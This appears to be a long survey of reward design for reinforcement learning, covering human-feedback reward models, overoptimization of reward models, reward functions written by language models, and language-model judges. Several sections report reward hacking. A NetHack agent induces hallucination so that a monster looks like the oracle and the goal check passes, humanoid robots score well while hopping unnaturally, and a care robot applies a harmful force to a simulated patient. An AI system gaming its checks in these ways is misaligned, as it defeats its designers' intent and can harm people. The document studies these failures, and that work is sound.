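Language models suit this method because people find it easier to compare two answers than to define a good one. In OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, researchers trained a model to write summaries, collected human comparisons of them, trained a reward model on the comparisons, and then used reinforcement learning to raise the summarising model's score. The reward model gave each complete summary one score instead of adding up rewards over a clip.

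Researchers then applied the method to question-answering and to general assistants. OpenAI trained InstructGPT, published in 2022, first to imitate answers written by people and then on a reward model's scores. This became a standard way to train chat models, although language models now make many of the comparisons. Some newer methods train the chat model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

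### Treating a written reward as evidence

Designers can keep a hand-written reward instead of replacing it with comparisons. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants. The agent assumes that the reward works well in the situations the designer had in mind but may be wrong elsewhere.

In their example, Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly, and to travel on dirt rather than grass where possible. She writes a reward and checks it on maps that contain only dirt, grass and targets. The robot then encounters lava. If it takes the reward literally, it may drive through the lava, because Alice never said how bad lava was.

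The method assumes that the probability of Alice writing a particular reward is proportional to

exp(β × the true return of the behaviour it produces on her maps)

where β expresses how good she is at designing rewards. The robot uses Bayes' rule to work backwards from the reward she wrote to the goals she might have had. A different penalty for grass would have changed the robot's route on her maps, so her choice is informative about grass. Any value for lava would have produced the same behaviour there, so her choice says nothing about lava.

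Suppose reaching the target is worth 10 and each ordinary square costs 1. The short route crosses three ordinary squares and two of lava, and the long route crosses nine ordinary squares. With three possible values for lava (all the numbers are invented), the returns are:

| Value of a lava square | Short route | Long route |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | −3 | 1 |
| −1 | 5 | 1 |
| +1 | 9 | 1 |
| **Average** | 3.7 | 1 |
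| **Worst case** | −3 | 1 |

A robot that maximises average reward across the reward functions it considers possible still crosses the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have it plan for the worst case, which makes it go around the lava.

The method also worked when the robot had only 50 numerical readings from each square and no lava detector. It was less successful when a classifier first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target, because lava could then look like the target.

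These were small simulated maps, and the designer's mistakes were simulated too. The robot also has to know which situations the designer considered, and its list of possible rewards must include something close to the right one. A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will also avoid good things, such as an unexpected pot of gold, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that it should ask the designer about such cases.

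### When people make mistakes or disagree

Every method here depends on a model of how people behave, and that model can be wrong. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a person almost never chooses the worse clip when the difference in reward is large; with a gap of 10, the chance is about 1 in 22,000. But people sometimes press the wrong button, and one such mistake could outweigh many correct answers in training. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which keeps the chance of a wrong choice at 5% or more, however large the gap.

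The formula also assumes that people judge a clip by the rewards within it. A chess player comparing two clips may prefer the one that ends in a better position, even if neither side has won anything yet. The reward model will then learn something closer to a value function. As with other forms of shaping, this can speed up learning but may change the best policy.

Disagreement between people causes a different problem. Suppose 60% of users prefer short answers and 40% prefer long ones. A single reward model can fit this by scoring short answers ln(60/40), or about 0.4, higher than long ones. A policy trained to maximise that reward will give short answers to everyone. The gap would be the same if every user only slightly preferred short answers, so it does not show whether users share a mild preference or are sharply divided.

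One solution is to learn several rewards, as Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) did for aggressive and timid driving in *Gran Turismo 7* in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*. The aggressive reward gave overtaking a weight of 2.7 and collisions almost no weight. The timid one gave overtaking no weight and penalised collisions with a weight of 2.4. A reward halfway between them would suit neither kind of driver. Separate rewards work when each user can have their own agent, but if everyone has to share one agent, somebody still has to decide how much each person's preferences count.

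### Too much of a good score

Even a fairly accurate reward model becomes misleading if training optimises hard enough for its score. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Asking people to judge every answer would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its comparisons of answers, optimised answers for the smaller models' scores, and checked the results with the gold model.

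The simplest way to optimise is best-of-n sampling, in which a language model writes n answers and the reward model picks its favourite. The gold score followed the curve

R = d(α − βd)

where α and β depend on the reward model, and d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the answers have moved from what the original model would write. With best-of-n, the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. If α is 1 and β is 0.25 (invented values), the curve gives:

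| Answers to choose from | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 147 | 2 | 1 |
| 22,000 | 3 | 0.75 |

The smaller reward model's score keeps rising down the table, but past 147 answers, a higher score goes with a worse answer. Gao and colleagues fitted the curve to tests with up to 1,000 answers and then confirmed it with 60,000. Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall in answer quality, described by the formula R = d(α − β log d).

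Part of the gap between the two scores arises because choosing high-scoring answers favors those the reward model overrates by chance. Suppose true quality and the reward model's errors are independent and follow bell curves of equal width. An answer that scores 2 points above average is then, on average, only 1 point above average in true quality. This effect alone would slow the improvement in true quality but not reverse it. True quality falls only if the reward model also makes worse errors on unusual answers or fails in some other systematic way.

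Larger reward models and more comparisons both delayed the decline, though with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models barely learned anything. Penalizing movement away from the original model had much the same effect as stopping training earlier. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

Methods that train directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model, have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve used for reinforcement learning also fitted these methods. Correcting for a bias towards long answers did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

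By 2026, the question had become how much improvement a given number of comparisons can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that in a simplified model the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. Training should therefore be allowed to move further from the original model as comparisons accumulate, but only in proportion to their logarithm.

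This is because finding a good answer is like picking the best of many random draws. The best of 1,000 draws from a bell curve lies about 3.2 standard deviations above the average, and the best of a million lies about 4.9 above it, so a thousand times as many draws increases the distance by only about half.

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, labelled by a reward model with 70 billion parameters. The formula fitted well, and far better than growth in proportion to M or its square root. But for their smallest reward model, growth in proportion to log M fitted almost equally well. Their theory assumes that researchers choose all the comparisons in advance. It therefore does not cover the loop that taught the robot to backflip, where new comparisons came from the agent's latest behaviour. They have not yet tested the theory with human judges or by training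 a policy.

### Checking whether a reward agrees with a person

Comparisons can also help people who still want to write the reward themselves. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, introduced the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which measures how closely a reward's ranking of behaviour matches a person's. If there are no ties, it is

(pairs ranked the same way − pairs ranked the opposite way) / all pairs

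A score of 1 means complete agreement and −1 means complete disagreement. Knox's car example has four options: arriving safely, staying parked, crashing, and a trip with a 10% chance of a crash. The reward's ranking matches most people's on five of the six possible pairs but puts the risky trip above staying parked, so it scores (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. Adding a potential-based bonus doesn't change the score as long as the compared options start from the same situations.

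Eleven people with experience of reinforcement learning tried the coefficient on the food-and-water grid. They repeatedly chose between two reward functions, guided by a ranking of 12 examples of behaviour. They picked the reward that trained better agents 65% of the time without the coefficient, 93% with it, and 95% with both the coefficient and a chart. They also found the work easier with the coefficient and finished faster on average, though the difference in time was not statistically significant.

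The ranking supposedly came from an expert, but the researchers had generated it from the same measure of success they used to judge the agents. The study therefore shows that the coefficient helps people use a good ranking, but not that a real expert would supply one.

The 2026 study was more realistic. Eleven practitioners set eight weights for a simulated lunar lander, guided by one researcher's comparisons of 148 pairs of clips. Six of them saw the coefficient, and agents trained on their rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the other five. The difference was statistically significant, but its size is very uncertain with groups this small. The people who saw the coefficient also reported a 30% lower workload. It did little to shorten the process, since they still changed their weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 for the others.

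Muslimani and colleagues therefore trained reward models to maximise a smooth version of the coefficient. Unlike the usual Bradley-Terry training, this version limits how much any one comparison can count, so a few mistaken choices do less damage. On the lunar lander, these rewards led to successful landings 70% of the time, compared with 50% for the usual method, though the difference could be due to chance. The hand-written reward that comes with the lander led to successful landings every time.

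## Language models that write reward functions

The lunar lander's hand-written reward worked better than the learned ones, but somebody had to write it. Now a person can describe the task in ordinary words and have a language model write the reward function as a short computer program. The program runs fast enough to score millions of steps, and people can read and edit it much more easily than a reward model.

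The first attempt is often poor, so most systems work in a loop. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), which compares many of them, describes five stages:

1. A language model writes candidate rewards from the task description and some information about the simulator.
2. The system checks that the code runs, and may discard candidates that look unpromising.
3. Reinforcement learning trains a separate policy on each remaining candidate.
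4. The system scores how each policy behaves.
5. It keeps the best candidate or candidates, and the language model revises them using the results.

In one run from the same paper, a simulated robot arm had to press a button. The language model wrote eight reward functions, and all passed the code check. The system trained a policy on each for a million steps. The best policy pressed the button in 89% of its attempts, and the worst never did. The system kept the best reward function, which had parts for reaching the button, pressing it and staying centred. It then showed the model how the value of each part had changed during training, and the model wrote a revised version.

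The same model wrote all eight rewards from the same description, and all were working programs, so only training showed which were good. The loop therefore takes a lot of computation, since eight candidates in each of five rounds require 40 training runs. Some of these runs add very little information. *Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process* (2025) describes a round in which two candidates differed only in their variable names.

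### Eureka against human-written rewards

The button-press run used Eureka, the method that much of this work has followed. In *Eureka*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write 16 rewards per round for five rounds, and repeated the search five times for each task, giving up to 400 candidates per task. They tested the method on 29 simulated tasks, from balancing a pole to opening a bottle with two robot hands, and compared the results with rewards written by the researchers who had designed the tasks.

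They report that Eureka outperformed the human-written rewards on 83% of the tasks, with an average improvement of 52%. That 83% is 24 tasks, but in their detailed results they say Eureka matched or exceeded human level on 24, so some of these may be ties.

The training settings had been tuned to suit the human-written rewards, which put Eureka at a disadvantage. But Eureka also had an advantage, because it picked its winner from hundreds of candidates using the same measure that decided the comparison. Its first-round rewards were generally worse than the human ones and overtook them only after revision. The experiment therefore shows that a large automatic search can beat the rewards experts had published with their tasks, but not that GPT-4 was better than an expert at writing a reward in a single attempt.

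Feedback between rounds improved the results. Two rounds of 16 candidate reward functions did better than one round of 32. When the model received only the overall score, and not a record of how each part of the reward had changed during training, the average result on nine of the tasks fell by 28.6%.

### What Eureka still took from people

Eureka needed people to supply a task description, the simulator's source code and a measure of success. The source code supplied the names of the variables that a reward could use. For one task, the description was "To open the cabinet door", and the success measure was 1 if the cabinet's position exceeded 0.39 and 0 otherwise.

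The success measure is the most important of the three because the search uses it to choose which reward to keep. It can also make up for a bad description. In a task named for closing a door, the official description is of a closed door that has to be opened, but the measure counts success when the door-handle distance is below 0.5. A search can recover from that wording only if it has the success measure.

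The part of the source code given to the language model can also leave out relevant information. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) examined a later release of Eureka and found that the success measure for two running robots used a variable missing from that part of the code. The model therefore had to write rewards without access to a variable used to choose between them.

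Ma, Liang and colleagues acknowledge that some goals, such as running with a stable gait, are hard to quantify, so they let a person watch the robot and comment in words. The person objected when a humanoid robot crouched like a duck and again when it hopped on one foot. The model once dropped a penalty it had added earlier, and the person had to ask for it back. Twenty other people then compared videos, and a large majority preferred this slightly slower robot to the one Eureka had selected for speed.

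In *Text2Reward*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2023) made such comments the main form of feedback. An expert first writes a short summary of the environment, after which the user needs no programming knowledge. Without comments, the model's rewards performed about as well as expert-written ones, or better, on 13 of 17 robot-arm tasks. Comments helped when the instruction was ambiguous. For example, a four-legged robot told to lie down ended up the wrong way up, and the user had to explain which way its body should face.

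### A model in place of the success measure

A search may produce dozens of policies, and watching videos of them takes time. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) gave most of this work to a vision-language model, which can interpret images as well as text. They aimed to match Gran Turismo Sophy, whose reward experts had spent so much effort tuning. They described the task only as "win races while obeying standard motorsport racing rules and maintaining good sportsmanship".

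In each of four rounds, a language model wrote ten rewards from a commented list of the game's variables, and the system trained agents on five of them. A vision-language model compared every pair of agents, using video and driving data, and one of the researchers commented on the winner. The team ran the whole search ten times and also tested two simpler versions. To meet the driving standard in the table, an agent must spend no more time in collisions or off the track than the worst of five Sophy agents.

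| Version | Met the driving standard | Finished higher than Sophy on average |
|---|---|---|
| Five agents per round, comments from a person | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| One agent per round, comments from a person | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Five agents per round, comments from a language model | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

The person's comments made the biggest difference to whether agents drove acceptably. The vision-language model was still useful for choosing between agents. It agreed with people familiar with the game 74% of the time, while those people agreed with each other 79% of the time. When the model had only video, it agreed with them 63% of the time.

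The system used the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, calculated from the model's earlier comparisons, to choose which five rewards to train agents with. This probably helped little, because the coefficient needed about 100 comparisons to predict well and each round produced only ten. The search also took a lot of computing time. A full Sophy agent takes about ten days to train on one powerful graphics chip and a dozen PlayStation 4 consoles. Each trial agent trained for a fifth as long, so training 20 of them one after another on the same equipment would take about 40 days.

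In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) describe RDA, a system that needs no human input after a person writes the instruction. RDA splits the instruction into smaller steps. A vision-language model watches each policy, scores every step from 0 to 1 and explains its scores. RDA keeps the reward function with the highest average score, then revises both the steps and the reward code.

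In one task, a humanoid robot had to walk to a package, stand behind it, maintain contact and push it to a target. Eureka's robot threw the package. One of RDA's early robots delivered it by leaning on it with its torso, which a success measure based on the package's position would have accepted. The vision-language model noticed that the hands were barely touching the box, and RDA changed the reward for moving the box to

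forward progress × the smaller of left-hand and right-hand contact

If one hand has full contact (1) and the other has none (0), the robot now earns nothing for pushing. The score for following the instruction rose from 0.30 to 0.68 over the search, although the robot had delivered the package successfully from early on.

The results for all 16 tasks were:

| Reward | Tabletop tasks: followed instruction | Tabletop tasks: succeeded | Humanoid tasks: followed instruction | Humanoid tasks: succeeded |
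|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.47 | Slightly above RDA |
| RDA | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.42 |

Lee and colleagues accept that Eureka succeeds more often on some tasks, but argue that RDA's advantage is that it follows instructions more closely. However, GPT-4.1 scored how closely instructions were followed, and GPT-5 was the judge inside the loop. Two models from the same developer may make the same mistakes, so human ratings would have been stronger evidence.

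### How much does the designer need to know?

All these methods start with a description of the task. *WATERFALL* (Triantafyllidis, Christianos and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a system can work without one. Its language model receives no goal, task description or success measure. It receives the same variables as the agent, and gets information about hidden objects only after the agent has found them. The paper calls this minimal information rather than none, because the model needs the list of variables to write code.

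The system starts with ten rewards, written in the styles of ten imaginary designers. A vision-language model compares the resulting agents in a Swiss tournament, which pairs agents with similar scores. At each checkpoint, the system makes another model call to decide whether to continue with a reward, revise it, abandon it or declare the task solved.

The tests were three puzzle games and a robot-arm task in which pressing one button uncovered another. When parts of the environment were hidden at first, WATERFALL earned higher returns than Eureka, Text2Reward and the other methods tested, even though most of those methods were given the goal. When everything was visible from the start, several of the other methods did better than before. The judge picked the more successful agent in 169 of 180 comparisons. The system marked a task as solved 11 times, and in 10 of those cases the reward passed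 a later check, which required most training runs to succeed at least half the time.

Like the agents that solved ARC-AGI-3, the system recovered a goal that the game's makers had chosen. The games contain keys, locked doors and treasure chests, and the models were trained on text about many games where the player is meant to open the door and reach the chest. Triantafyllidis and colleagues acknowledge that the judge relies on knowledge from this training and that the same behaviour can fit several goals.

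| Method | Description of the task? | What the language model reads about the environment | Who or what judges the behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eureka | Yes | Simulator code | A success measure written by people |
| Text2Reward | Yes | An expert's summary | A person |
| Gran Turismo | Yes | A commented list of variables | A vision-language model, then a person |
| RDA | Yes | Simulator code | A vision-language model |
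| WATERFALL | No | Variables the agent can observe | A vision-language model |

### Six methods under the same conditions

The published results are hard to compare because the methods used different language models, learning algorithms and tasks. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* therefore introduced BIRD, a common framework containing 14 published methods. The researchers compared six of them on up to 21 simulated tasks, with Claude Opus 5 writing every reward.

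| Method | How it searches | How it ranks candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Eureka | Revises the best reward of the round | Reference reward |
| REvolve | Evolves several separate groups of rewards | Reference reward |
| RF-Agent | Explores a tree of revisions and can return to earlier branches | Reference reward |
| R* | Swaps parts between rewards and refits their numbers | Reference reward |
| CARD | Revises one reward at a time | No ranking |
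| RDA | Revises the best reward, step by step | Vision-language model |

The reference reward is the hand-written one that comes with the environment. The language model never had access to it, but four of the methods used it to choose between candidates. On the Meta-World robot-arm tasks, they used a simple success signal instead. So the automatic search often still relied on a person's reward to pick the best of the model's rewards.

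REvolve performed best on three of the four groups of tasks and did worse than RDA on the fourth. Otherwise, no method consistently beat another by a clear margin. CARD did worse than the others, but by less than one would expect given that it used about a tenth as much training.

Later rounds brought smaller gains, probably because the language model mostly adjusted the weights of existing terms. In a separate test of Eureka with 16 candidates, results on seven of ten robot-arm tasks were about the same whether the model wrote all 16 at once or revised them over several rounds. On the other three, writing them all at once gave the worst results.

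The researchers also tested 30 design choices by adding them to Eureka, RDA and CARD on nine tasks. Only four clearly helped:

- testing the version of the policy that earned the most of its own reward during training, instead of the final version
- giving the language model a summary of the results
- ranking candidates by task success
- including the last four turns of the conversation in the prompt

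Showing the model the simulator's source code, giving it tips on reward design and keeping a population of 16 candidates had no clear benefit. Effects varied a lot between tasks, so some of these choices may help on particular tasks.

The researchers started from RDA and tried 24 configurations on four robot-arm tasks, stopping when one beat RDA's score by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1. In this configuration, called ERA-U, the language model explains its design before writing code, and the judge sees the simulator's readings as well as pictures. ERA-U also tests the version of the policy that scored highest on the reward it was trained with. ERA-S differs only in ranking candidates by the reference reward.

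Across all 21 tasks, ERA-S ranked first and ERA-U second. They kept those places when the researchers excluded every task used during development. But leaving aside one task that every method solved, older methods had the highest average on 7 of the other 20.

### What the high scores looked like

Two of the researchers then watched 257 video clips and rated how fully each policy had completed its task. For most tasks they also rated how natural the behaviour looked. The table shows how closely the order of the clips by completion rating matched their order by benchmark score, where 1 means a complete match.

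| Tasks | Clips | Agreement | Average benchmark score | Average human rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm (Meta-World) | 79 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Simple simulated bodies (MuJoCo) | 41 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Care robot (Assistax) | 70 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.45 |
| Humanoid robot (HumanoidBench) | 67 | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.10 |

The errors went in opposite directions. People rated the care robot too generously because they often could not see whether its tool was touching the patient. They rated the humanoid far below its benchmark score because it was not walking or crawling in any ordinary sense.

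Nine of the 67 humanoid policies earned more than 75% of the reference reward, but the raters judged all nine unnatural, and some flailed their limbs. To test whether the reward was at fault, the researchers wrote two simple policies by hand, one that hopped while facing backwards and one that rocked in place. Both earned a similar reward, so the hand-written reward already allowed unnatural movement to score well.

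In a simulator, the care robot's policy for scratching a patient's itch earned at least 75% of the reference reward, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons. That is roughly the weight of 300 kilograms, enough to cause a real patient severe pain.

The study is small. It had only two raters, both of whom helped write the paper, and only 24 clips received completion ratings from both. Their agreement was 0.83 on completion but 0.54 on naturalness, and the estimate for the care robot is so uncertain that the true agreement could be close to zero. Still, few people would call hopping backwards a normal way to walk, and the force on the patient's arm was measured, so it doesn't depend on the raters' opinions.

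The researchers nevertheless draw two lessons in favour of search. Automatic search can find better rewards than people write by hand, and it can also improve the search method itself, as the two ERA recipes show. Their own experiments support the second lesson. They rely on Eureka for the first because they did not rank human-written rewards against the other methods. RDA's comparison also supports the first lesson.

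Both lessons concern scores, and a better search finds more of whatever behaviour the score allows. ERA-S, the highest-ranked method, selects humanoid policies using the same reward that the hopping robot exploited. ERA-U avoids that reward but depends on a vision-language model, whose ratings of high-scoring clips were about twice as far from the benchmark as human ratings were. Neither method produced consistently successful and natural behaviour on the humanoid or care tasks. The researchers expect stronger methods to widen the gap between what scores well and what people intend, unless natural behaviour becomes part of the goal or the feedback. They have not tested this prediction, but it is consistent with the traffic simulation, in which only the larger networks learned to block the ramp.

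Adding a video judge would not have protected the patient, because force is hard to see on video. Assistax includes a separate reward representing what patients prefer. The scratching policy scored poorly on it, but the search had not used that reward to choose between candidates.

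## Language models that judge behaviour

A language model can supply the reward itself, instead of writing a program that computes it. The developer describes the behaviour they want, the model judges what the agent did, and training tries to earn better verdicts. This suits goals that people can describe in words but would struggle to program. It takes four main forms:

| Form | What the model receives | How the reward follows |
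|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | A description of the wanted behaviour and a record of what the agent did | 1 for yes, 0 for no |
| Similarity | A picture and a sentence describing the goal | The closer the match, the higher the reward |
| Comparison | Two situations or two answers | A reward model learns from the choices and scores new cases |
| Rubric | An answer and a written list of criteria | Points for each criterion the answer meets |

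### A yes-or-no question

*Reward Design with Language Models* (Kwon, Xie and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-3 to judge an agent's behaviour. Each prompt contained a description of the task, the user's examples or description of good behaviour, a written record of the episode, and a question asking whether the agent had behaved as the user wanted. A short program turned the answer into a reward of 1 or 0.

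In one test, an agent negotiated with a partner over books, hats and balls, and the user wanted it to negotiate in a particular style. For example, the user might want a "versatile" negotiator, meaning one that never makes the same proposal twice. The judge received three sample negotiations, each marked yes or no with a short explanation, but not the definition itself. Across four styles, its verdicts were right 90% of the time. Agents trained on those verdicts negotiated in the requested style 80% of the time, compared with 84% for agents trained on the true definitions and 33% for agents trained on an ordinary classifier fitted to the same three examples. The classifier needed hundreds more examples to match the judge.

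In a simpler game, the agent had to accept or reject a share of some money. When the prompt contained one example, removing its explanation lowered the judge's accuracy by about 32 percentage points. This makes sense because a user who rejects 20% of the money might reject anything below 30% or anything below 60%, and the example alone can't show which.

Du (2023), in *Human-Centric Reward Design*, describes a vision-language model trained on human-labelled video clips to judge whether an agent has completed its task. In a simulated household, people themselves reached only about 88% accuracy because they disagreed about what counted as success.

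### Similarity between a picture and a sentence

CLIP is a pair of neural networks, one for pictures and one for text, that each turn their input into a list of numbers. Its developers trained it on pictures with captions, so that a picture and a sentence that belong together get similar lists. The reward is the cosine similarity of the two lists:

similarity = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

If a picture has the list (0.6, 0.8) and a sentence has the list (0.8, 0.6), the score is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96. Real lists contain hundreds of numbers. A robot told to open a drawer would get more reward as its camera view became more similar to the sentence "an open drawer". This gives a reward at every step without asking a model any questions.

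However, similarity is a crude measure of success. One version in Du's thesis compares a goal with a written description of what the agent has just done. An agent that chopped down a tree was also very likely to earn the reward for chopping grass, presumably because the two phrases are similar.

### Comparing moments in NetHack

Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Motif*, used comparisons to train agents for NetHack, a game in which the player explores a randomly generated dungeon and has to start again after dying. Between 10% and 20% of its screens show a short message, such as "The door opens." The method has four steps:

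1. The researchers collected about ten million screens from agents that were learning to maximise the game score, and drew 500,000 pairs.
2. Llama 2, a language model with 70 billion parameters, read the two messages in each pair and chose the one that suggested better play, or neither.
3. A small network learned to score messages from these choices, using the Bradley-Terry model.
4. New agents trained on the network's scores, with or without the game's own reward.

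Messages in the lower half of the network's ranking gave no reward. The researchers also divided the reward for a message by the cube of the number of times it had appeared in that game, so a message worth 2 at first was worth 0.25 the second time and about 0.07 the third. Without this rule, agents got stuck looking for armour and weapons, which the judge rated highly but the agents had no action for using.

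Agents trained only on Motif's reward achieved a higher game score than agents trained on the score itself, and agents trained on both did better still. The score-trained agents hurried down to levels where the monsters were too strong for them. The Motif-trained agents fought more, gained experience and lived longer. Motif also rewards opening a door before the agent knows what is behind it, so it works partly like a value function. On two tasks that gave a reward only for reaching the third or fourth level, agents trained on the task's reward never succeeded, even with a bonus from random network distillation, while agents trained on Motif's reward made substantial progress.

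This result drew on more than Llama 2's knowledge. The prompt included hints that recommended killing monsters, collecting gold and going downstairs, and the screens came from agents trained on the score. The agents still played well when the researchers removed the hints.

Later work relaxed some of Motif's requirements. *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback* (2024) matched Motif's performance on tasks with sparse rewards using only the agent's own experience, so nobody had to collect screens beforehand. *MaestroMotif* (Klissarov et al., 2025) built a separate reward for each skill from a written description.

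### The agent that hallucinated its goal

One NetHack task gave a reward of 50 for finding the oracle, a character who lives more than five levels down. Agents trained on both this reward and Motif's succeeded about 30% of the time, although they almost never left the first level.

*Wireheading and misalignment by composition on NetHack*, by Pierluca D'Oro, who co-led the project, describes what the agent did. It survived for thousands of steps until it met a monster called a yellow mold, which it killed and ate. Eating the mold made the agent hallucinate, so other monsters looked like random characters. The agent then stayed close to a monster without attacking until that monster happened to look like the oracle. The task's program checked only whether the oracle's symbol was next to the agent's, so it recorded a success.

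Agents trained on the task's reward alone learned nothing useful, while those trained on Motif's reward alone played sensibly. Klissarov and colleagues call the result "misalignment by composition", because it appeared only when they added the two rewards. The flaw was in the hand-written check, but agents learned the skills to exploit it from Motif's reward. When the researchers stopped counting hallucinated oracles, agents trained on both rewards still found the real one, though less often.

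A small change to the prompt also stopped agents from using the trick. The new wording asked Llama 2 to compare "messages" instead of "descriptions" and to comment on its uncertainty, and agents trained on the resulting reward went down the dungeon as intended. A developer could not have predicted this difference by reading the two prompts.

### Judging play compared with playing

A language model that can judge play could also choose the moves. Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues compared these two uses in *On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making* (2025), with tests on web pages, the word game Wordle, NetHack and a simulated robot arm. They had GPT-4o choose actions directly, giving it worked examples and a chance to criticise its own plans. To test judging, they had smaller open models compare situations, then used ordinary reinforcement learning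 to train an agent on the resulting reward.

The agents trained on comparisons did much better everywhere except on web pages, where the two approaches were about equal. One likely reason is that judging only requires recognising progress, while acting also requires knowing what each action will do. In a separate test, language models were often poor at telling the real result of an action from a random one.

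The trained agents had practised each task and GPT-4o had not, which gave the reward approach an advantage in the comparison. Klissarov and colleagues report that using the language model for rewards also made better use of computing power than fine-tuning it to act. GPT-4o is an old model, though, and newer ones can act very well, as their ARC-AGI-3 scores show. Speed is a more lasting advantage of the reward approach. Robots may need to make 50 decisions per second, and a small network trained on a language model's judgements can run much faster than the model itself.

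The same study compared four sources of reward. Only comparisons worked in all four settings. Asking the model for a score from 0 to 5 worked nearly as well on web pages but much worse in NetHack. How well reward code worked depended heavily on which variables it could use. Similarity, measured with CLIP for pictures and another network for text, did worst.

Comparisons also fail when the judge misinterprets the images. In one robot-arm task, the trained agents succeeded only 15% of the time. Fine-tuning the judge on about 100 captioned images clearly improved the agents' performance.

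### Written principles and rubrics

Anthropic's Constitutional AI, published in 2022, applied AI feedback to chat models. People first wrote a short list of principles. A model then answered harmful requests, criticised its answers against a principle, rewrote them, and was trained on the rewritten versions. Next, a model used the principles to choose the better answer in each pair, and a reward model learned from its choices. Human comparisons still taught the model to be helpful, but the written principles replaced human labels for harmlessness.

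A principle applies to many requests, while a rubric can list what a good answer to one particular request should contain. Rubrics became a common source of reward from 2025 on, because they let developers use reinforcement learning on reports and other work that has no single right answer. In the simplest version, a judge decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and the reward is

total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

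Suppose a program has to explain to a beginner why a chess move was a mistake (the rubric and the answers are invented):

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the threat the pupil missed | 5 | Yes | No |
| Suggests a better move that works | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Uses only words a beginner knows | 2 | No | Yes |
| **Score** | | **0.8** | **0.5** |

Swapping the weights for the first and last criteria gives A a score of 0.5 and B a score of 0.8. The judge's verdicts stay the same, but training now favours simple explanations over complete ones.

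Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward*, used rubrics to train a model to write small web applications. For each request, a language model wrote a rubric by following general rules that people had laid down. A second model, Claude Opus 4.8, read the finished code and listed its faults. Code with syntax errors earned 0, and code that seemed unable to run earned 0.1. All other code earned

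0.2 + 0.8 × (1 − total penalty)

with these penalties for each requirement it failed to meet in full:

| Type of requirement | Missing | Wrong or unusable | Minor flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core feature | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| Correct rule or calculation | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Visual effect | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.02 |

For example, a chess clock might let a player's time run below zero (a penalty of 0.12) and fail to highlight the running clock (0.15). The penalties total 0.27, so the reward is 0.2 + 0.8 × (1 − 0.27) = 0.784.

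Training used GRPO, with eight answers to each request. The results on MiniAppBench, a test of interactive web applications, were:

| Reward | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 26.85% |
| 1 if the application met every requirement, otherwise 0 | 27.00% |
| Graded, as above | 33.00% |
| Graded, with feedback on which code was at fault | 41.25% |

The all-or-nothing reward barely helped, probably because most groups of answers contained no complete success. The graded reward could separate a nearly finished application from a broken one. For the last row, the judge also identified the faulty code. If an answer was worse than its group's average, the code directly at fault counted three times as much in the update. If the answer was better than average, faulty code kept its normal weight and the rest counted slightly more. Penalising faulty code in good answers as well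 gave only 37%.

The model's score on a second benchmark also rose, from 71.71 to 76.19. But its pass rate on MiniAppBench's category of practical tools fell from about 32% to 24%. The judge read the code but never ran the applications, so it could have missed faults that appear only in use.

### Testing the checks first

A rubric's reliability depends on how its criteria are checked. Feng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Engine*, give the example of a weekly report that lists a completion rate of 92% when the source data give 78%. A judge that reads only the report may score it highly because it is well presented. Reward Engine therefore attaches a procedure to each criterion, such as recalculating the rate from the data, and records the expected value (78%), the observed value (92%) and the result (fail).

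The system also tests these checks before using them. It creates examples that should pass, examples with a deliberate error, and near misses. Other language models label the examples without seeing the checks. If a check's result differs from a label, the system tries to repair the check. It accepts a repair only if it fixes at least one mismatch, breaks nothing that worked before, and gives every example a verdict. The checks then stay fixed while the agent uses them to revise its work and choose between versions.

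Feng and colleagues tested this on two sets of tasks, ran each task three times, and counted how often all three runs succeeded:

| | Office tasks | Claw-Eval tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 45.0% | 78.4% |
| Always using the revised version | 56.0% | 87.5% |
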